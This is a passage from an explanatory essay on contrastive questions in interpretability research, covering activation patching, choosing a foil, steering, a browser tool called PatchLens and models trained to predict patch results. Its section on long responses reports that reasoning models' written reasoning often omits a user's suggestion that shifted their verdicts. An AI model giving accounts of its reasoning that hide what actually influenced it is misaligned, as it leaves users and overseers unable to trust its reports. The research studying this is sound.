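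The researchers also tested the method on longer texts. In one test, they steered GPT-2 XL from writing men's biographies towards writing women's. In others, they replaced one token in the prompt for a Reddit comment. The table shows how often the most likely meaning changed.

| Test | What counted as meaning | Changed, same token noise | Changed, Pona and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | Profession | 40% | 4% |
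| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | Groups that a language model found | 38% | 12% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | Emotion | 32% | 2% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL | Groups that a language model found | 54% | 27% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Emotion | 37% | 5% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Groups that a language model found | 67% | 41% |

These results are less surprising than they look, because the method uses the original meaning to choose the new text. Whether the meaning should stay stable also depends on the question. If someone wants the same biography with a different gender, the profession should stay the same. But if they want to know what steering does to the model, a change of profession is part of the answer, and this method would mostly hide it.

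For the question about Karpathy, the labels could be "invents a paper" and "admits ignorance", each covering every wording of that response. Someone would still have to check which papers exist and who wrote them. The method also needs many samples from the model, which Pona and colleagues consider its main limitation.

### Comparing the model before and after training

If training may be the cause, researchers can give two versions of the model the same prompt and compare them. The comparison answers a bi-factual question about time, such as "Why does the model refuse this request now when it used to help?"

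Ravfogel and colleagues compared Llama 3 in this way with a version trained further to follow instructions, again using the same noise. One prompt began a biography of Richard Joseph Grosh, who was an academic. The original model's text described him as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the later model's text described him as a politician. Both careers were invented, so the extra training changed the error without correcting it.

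However, that sentence opened an encyclopedia article, and the extra training might matter more when a user asks a question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about Michael Batkin suggest that it does. The model filled in pickleball as his sport when the researchers gave it a plain sentence to complete, but declined to answer when they asked in a conversation format. The test varied the format rather than the stage of training, but its result fits the researchers' account of what the later training does.

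Comparing two versions of a model can show that training made the difference, but not which part of the training. To find that out, researchers would have to train more copies without some examples, which is expensive for a large model.

### Following a change through a long response

Many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer. Two responses to the same prompt can differ greatly in wording, so it is hard to tell which differences a change of prompt produced. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by running the same written response after two different prompts and comparing the probabilities the model gives to each next token.

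The prompts asked whether the author of a story about a moral dilemma was in the wrong. In one version, the user also suggested that the author was in the wrong. With the suggestion, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for a small Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small DeepSeek-R1 model. The reasoning often didn't mention the suggestion. In samples of 500 responses, a keyword search found explicit mentions in only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek, though it may have missed some.

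To find where the suggestion had its effect, Im and colleagues first trained a small network to edit the model's activations at a middle layer so that the probabilities after one prompt would match those after the other. The method works even when the prompts have different lengths, because it doesn't require matching up every token. The most important edits were often at the tokens of the question itself and at line breaks, indentation and punctuation in the response.

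They then checked this with activation patching at those tokens, using the model's real activations. They measured the result as

recovery = 1 − (distance after patching / distance before patching)

where the distance is the average difference between the two sets of next-token probabilities, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. If patching reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.4, the recovery is 20%.

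| Model | One group of tokens | Question and filler tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 11.4% (filler tokens) | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek | 11.3% (question) | 19.3% |

Here "filler" means line breaks and indentation for Gemma, and line breaks and punctuation for DeepSeek. Patching the chosen tokens recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. The chosen tokens therefore carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80% of the shift in output remained.

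Im and colleagues call the recovered part substantial, which seems to overstate it. The rest may come from influence spread thinly over many other tokens, or from unpatched activations compensating for the patched ones, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a separate hidden reason.

The network that edits activations did better on DeepSeek, recovering 47.8% of the shift. It could edit every token, and the researchers had trained it to match the output. The result shows that changes at one layer can recover more of the shift. It doesn't show that the unpatched tokens normally carry the rest, because a trained edit can produce the right output in a way the model wouldn't.

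The recovery score also covers the whole response, not just the verdict. In one example, patching made the model more likely to say that an author felt "guilt" after an apology and less likely to say "suspicious". A patch could recover 16% of the overall shift and nearly all, or almost none, of the change in the verdict. To explain why the model answered "in the wrong" rather than "not in the wrong", the researchers would need to measure the logit difference between those two verdicts at the point where the model gives its answer.

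Patching can have much larger effects on reasoning when the foil is exact. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models chains of made-up facts to follow, so that changing one step would lead to a known different answer. For Qwen3-4B, patching the activations where the model stated a step produced that answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patches at random positions. These are shares of cases, while the 16% and 19% are shares of a shift in probabilities, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the 16% and 19% are low at least partly because the task was open-ended.

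Editing the step's text instead produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane argue that text edits overstate how much the original answer depended on the step, because the model may simply read the edited text. But patching at a single layer could understate that dependence, since even patching the original fact in the prompt changed the answer in only 83% of cases.

### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

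A user could also ask the model itself what would have led to the foil. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions where a smallest edit did exist. Seven language models predicted, for example, whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected a model's prediction for every possible combination of inputs, so they knew which changes would have reversed that prediction.

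When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave changes that worked every time, but they overshot by 16% to 50% of the largest possible distance, depending on the dataset. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, it gave the largest house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases.

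When asked for the *smallest* change, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of one model's reasoning and found that the model didn't try to predict its own behaviour. It often wrote as if another system had made the prediction. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised the share of changes that worked from 21.4% to only 23.3%. The researchers don't claim that models can't make such predictions, and newer models may be better at them.

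These questions had two possible answers and at most four features, and the researchers could check every suggestion by running it in a new conversation. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on more complicated inputs. A model might say it would have admitted ignorance about Karpathy's papers if the user had asked it to be careful. The user can test this too, but will need to try both versions of the question several times.

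## Whether mechanistic explanations should use the asker's foil

A user might ask why a model invented a paper rather than admitting ignorance. The foil is clear, but researchers may find a slightly different contrast easier to test, and they then have to decide how much weight to give the user's foil. A *foil-first* researcher starts from the user's contrast. A *mechanism-first* researcher works out how the model produces outputs of this kind, then uses that account to answer questions about particular foils. A *purpose-first* researcher picks the contrast that serves the explanation's purpose.

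### The case for each approach

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the best argument for starting from the foil, although they were writing about text classifiers, not patching. They argue that explanations have to be contrastive to mean much to people, and that people can misread even an accurate explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg studied classifiers made of two parts. A *selector* highlights some words in a text, and a *predictor* chooses a label from those words alone. The selector can make the decision itself and pass it to the predictor through the pattern of highlights. The highlights may therefore not explain the decision faithfully, although researchers had accepted them as faithful because the predictor saw nothing else. When Jacovi and Goldberg gave another classifier only the positions of the highlights, it predicted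 one model's decisions about film reviews with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The selector might also judge a review by the word "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed". The reader would learn which word the predictor used but misunderstand why the review got its label.

The same thing could happen with patching. In the invented example about "Paris is the capital of", patching the activation at "Paris" restored 0.8 of the difference between France and Italy but none of the difference between France and Europe. Someone who asked about Italy and saw only the result for Europe might conclude that the word "Paris" made no difference.

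The best argument for starting from the mechanism is that one good account can answer many questions. In the multiplication example, someone who knows that the model multiplies *a* and *b* can predict the result of every contrast run. This fits Gijsbers's view that a contrastive explanation is part of a fuller one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to measure this advantage. They collect "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is *co-explanation*, or how much better an explanation E predicts several observations together than one at a time:

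co-explanation = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose one patch brings back "France" when the foil is Italy, and another does so when the foil is Spain. Under a general account, a single activation carries the city's name whatever the foil, and there is a 50% chance that we patched that activation. The two patches then succeed or fail together, so both succeed with probability 0.5, and co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1. With a separate account for each foil, each giving an independent 50% chance of success, both patches would succeed with probability 0.25 and co-explanation would be 0.

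Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits poorly on this virtue because researchers mostly study them one at a time. This favours the mechanism-first approach, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't apply the measure to foils.

However, researchers who look for the general mechanism first still have to choose a second input to compare with each original input when they use patching. The mechanism they find may look general but apply only to the contrasts in their dataset.

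The purpose-first approach starts from the fact that people use explanations for different things. Jacovi and Goldberg list disputing a decision, debugging a model and deciding whether to take its advice. Someone disputing a decision may need to compare their case with one that differs only in gender, while a developer may need to compare an error with a similar input that the model gets right. In philosophy, *explanatory pluralism* is the view that different interests call for different explanations.

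Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call their framework pluralist, but they mean that an explanation can be good in several ways. They treat each of these virtues as a sign that the explanation is true. One virtue is *fruitfulness*, or success beyond the original data, and they count practical usefulness as a form of it. Their framework therefore gives little support to the purpose-first approach, since on their view a person's purpose can determine which question to ask without making an answer correct.

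### Four hard cases

A foil can rest on a false belief. Suppose someone tells a chatbot their mother's name on Monday. On Tuesday, with the memory feature off, they start a new conversation and ask why the chatbot forgot the name rather than remembering it. A researcher who starts from the user's foil could put the name in a second prompt, get the model to answer correctly, and find the activations that carry the name. The user might then think the model had stored the name and failed to find it. A researcher who knows how the system works can tell the user that the name was never in Tuesday's input. The foil is still useful because it reveals what the user has misunderstood.

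**Users with different foils.** A single patched run gives a logit for every possible next token, so a researcher can compare "France" with "Italy", "Spain" and "Europe" without running the model again. But this only helps with the outcome contrast. Patching with the Rome prompt does little to explain why the model didn't write "Spain", because neither prompt favours Spain, so the researcher would also need a prompt about Madrid. If patching with the Rome and Madrid prompts identifies the same parts of the model, one general account can serve both users who expected "Italy" and users who expected "Spain". Someone who expected "Europe" would need a different experiment.

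A developer could choose a foil that hides a model's bias. Suppose a company's hiring model rejects a woman, and the company explains why the model rejected her rather than another woman with ten more years of experience. Patching between the two applications could correctly identify parts of the model that handle experience, but it would miss parts that respond only to gender, because gender is the same in both. The purpose-first approach doesn't prevent this if the company's purpose determines the foil. A mechanism-first researcher at the company could also avoid finding those parts by studying only pairs of women. The foil-first approach works better if the applicant chooses the foil, but she may not know to ask about gender, and the company might still choose the second input.

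A separate experiment for every question can require many runs. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the models available in PatchLens, has 126 layers, so patching every layer at every token of a ten-token prompt would take 1,260 runs. A user with a new foil might need another 1,260. The work behind a general account can be reused for many questions. The account could also suggest a few activations to patch for a particular foil, although patching only those could miss parts of the model that matter only for that foil.

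None of the three approaches is best in every case, but they can be combined. The asker's foil should determine which outputs the researcher compares. The researcher can use what is already known about the mechanism to expose false beliefs and shorten the search, and can then consider purpose when deciding which questions are worth an experiment, as long as the developer's purpose isn't the only one that counts.

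### Where the contrasts meet and part

The type of contrast partly determines how closely patching can match a question. The table is based on an analysis of how patching works, not on a study.

| Type of foil | What the asker wants to know | What patching can set up | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another output | Why the model gave this output rather than that one | A second input that gives the foil, scored by the logit difference | The asker didn't choose the second input, and others would also give the foil |
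| Another person's case | Why the model treated two people differently | Runs on both people's data, if the parts line up | The people may differ in many ways, and one patch may carry several differences |
| Another time or model version | Why the answer has changed | Runs on the old and new inputs, or on both versions of the model | Two versions may represent the same information differently, and patching can't show which training caused the change |
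| A norm | Why the model departed from what is usual or proper | A run on a typical case, or average activations from many cases | An average may match no real case, and what usually happens may not be what should happen |

The question and the experiment match closely when the question already contains both inputs, as when someone compares two people. They can match even more closely when the asker specifies one change to a single person's data.

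### When the asker specifies the change

Someone might ask why a model predicted this risk of infection for a child rather than the risk it would have predicted if the child had not been Black. The question specifies a change to the input, and the foil is the output that change produces. A prediction satisfies *counterfactual fairness* if the two outputs are the same.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* uses pairs of this kind to study a model for tabular data. It uses two datasets, one of 1,686 children for predicting urinary tract infections and one of 6,172 defendants for predicting who will reoffend within two years.

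The researchers changed the race listed in people's records in two ways. The first changed only race. In the second, a language model also changed any features it predicted race would affect, and the researchers discarded records that broke causal relationships estimated from the data. They used the differences between the model's activations on the original and changed records at one layer to find a direction, then added this direction to the model's activations to reduce the effect of race, a technique called *activation steering*.

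They measured the effect of race as the average size of the difference between the predictions for the original and changed records. The table shows how much steering at a fixed strength changed this effect, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Records used to find the direction | Change when tested on children | Change when tested on defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Children, only race changed | −0.154 | −0.089 |
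| Defendants, only race changed | −0.125 | +0.165 |
| Children, related features also changed | −0.021 | −0.018 |
| Defendants, related features also changed | −0.088 | −0.046 |

The effect of race fell significantly in seven of the eight tests. But "the same person with a different race" can mean more than one thing. Changing only race usually led to larger reductions, but also to the one large increase. The researchers suspect this increase happened because they left features closely correlated with race unchanged. They also caution that the comparison is imperfect because the two sets of records differed in size and filtering. So even an asker who specifies the change needs to say what else should change with it.

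The measure also doesn't show whether race raised or lowered a particular person's predicted risk, which that person would want to know. If race raises one person's predicted risk by 0.1 and lowers another's by 0.1, the average size of the effect is 0.1.

A smaller effect of race doesn't show where the model uses race, either. For example, steering that made the model give everyone the same probability would reduce the effect to zero. The researchers chose layer 10 by disabling each layer in turn, but disabling layer 10 reduced the effect by only 1.6%. They conclude that this layer contains a representation of race that both tasks share. Most directions also worked on the other dataset, which gives this conclusion some support, but the 1.6% reduction suggests that the effect mostly passes through other parts of the model or that other layers can compensate when layer 10 is disabled.

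The researchers also used patching to split the effect of race into a part that passes through the layer and a part that bypasses it. Steering mainly reduced the bypassing part. They interpret the bypassing part as the effect of race itself rather than of features correlated with race, but their patching distinguished effects by whether they pass through the layer, which is a different distinction.

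### Letting non-experts run the experiment

People who can run their own patching experiments can in principle choose their own contrasts. PatchLens, the browser tool by Lincroft and colleagues, lets people without technical training run such experiments. It shows each of two prompts as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the token that the model's state at that point comes closest to predicting. The user drags a cell from one grid to the same layer of the other, and a third grid shows the patched run.

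Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, who used code to read a model's internal states in this way. The students could write single prompts about questions that interested them, but struggled to turn these into more general experiments. PatchLens therefore offers guided activities. Whoever writes an activity chooses the prompt pairs for patching and checks beforehand that they give clear results.

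The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive tool for teaching people about the parts of a language model. The researchers analysed results from 61 people with no formal background in AI, of whom 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer. On a 13-question test, PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more. This leaves open whether Transformer Explainer taught people more, but makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely. PatchLens users reported slightly lower mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8.

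The participants also rated whether they could explain why a language model gave one response rather than another. These ratings rose for more people in the PatchLens group than in the other group, but the difference was too uncertain to show an advantage (odds ratio 1.56, 95% interval 0.57 to 4.30). PatchLens users rated their understanding higher than their test accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine in the other group, so their confidence is weak evidence that they could answer a contrastive question.

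PatchLens users could choose the contrast by writing both prompts. Twenty-one of the 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. This doesn't show how many created their own pair for patching, because the software recorded one prompt per run and the researchers counted the second prompt of a pair only if the participant had also run it separately. One participant spent a long time trying to drag cells and doubted that it had worked.

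Many of the participants' own prompts reused a form from the tutorial with new content, such as a question about the capital of Australia. A future tutorial could build on this by first having users state what the model wrote and what they expected instead. It could then suggest several second prompts that produce the expected answer and explain what each keeps the same.

### Models that predict the result of a patch

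Researchers have also trained language models to predict patching results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from a dataset of facts. A typical pair of prompts was "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The trained model, or *explainer*, received the original prompt, the location of the patch and the activation from the other prompt. It had to predict whether the patch would change the most likely next token, and if so, to what.

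An explainer based on Qwen3-8B got both parts right for 64% of patches to Qwen3-8B itself. An explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B got both right for 54%, and Qwen3-8B without this training did so for 5%. Li and colleagues take the difference between 64% and 54% as evidence that a model can learn to use information about its own workings that other models lack. The better explainer still got at least one part wrong for more than a third of the patches, and Li and colleagues say that people should check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

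These explainers answer questions that an experimenter would ask. Each question already specifies the patch, so someone must have chosen a second prompt and run the model on it. The two prompts in a pair always call for the same kind of fact, so the training data covers contrasts like France versus Italy but not France versus Europe.

Training an explainer doesn't clearly reduce the computation needed either. The explainer in this test was about the same size as the model it explained, so predicting one patch would take roughly as much computation as performing it. An explainer could save more if it could identify the important layers without a separate question about each patch.

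*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper with some of the same authors, suggests training models to answer broader questions, such as which layer retrieves the location of Paris. It also discusses models that describe their own behaviour, for example by saying they would refuse one request but not another. Such a description is closer to what users ask, and a user can check it by sending both requests. But it tells the user only that the model treats the requests differently, not why.

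To train an explainer for users' questions, researchers could collect real questions and the foils people had in mind, run suitable patching experiments, and train on the results. They would still need to choose the second input for each experiment, and the explainer would learn from those choices.

### Reporting which contrast was tested

An experiment on a different contrast can still be useful if the asker knows about the difference. The researcher can make this clear in the following steps:

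1. Before the experiment, record the asker's question and foil, and note whether the asker stated the foil or someone else inferred it.
2. Check whether the system could have produced the foil. If it couldn't, explain why instead of patching.
3. State the contrast actually tested, including both inputs, the outputs compared and anything important that the inputs share.
4. Report the gap between this contrast and the asker's. If possible, repeat the experiment with another input that gives the same foil, and say whether the result changes.

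Here is how the third and fourth steps might look for three of the questions discussed so far.

| Asker's contrast | Contrast tested | Gap to report |
|---|---|---|
| "France" rather than "Italy" | The Paris prompt and the Rome prompt, scored by France's logit minus Italy's | The asker didn't mention Rome, and the test can't detect parts that respond only to the idea of a capital |
| An invented paper rather than an admission of ignorance | Average activations for familiar and unfamiliar names | The result describes a tendency and may not explain this particular reply |
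| A child's predicted risk rather than the risk if the child had not been Black | The child's record with only race changed | Features related to race stay the same, which may make the changed record unrealistic |

Recording the foil first also helps with the hiring example. If the rejected applicant asked about gender and the company tested experience, an auditor could see that the company had answered a different question.
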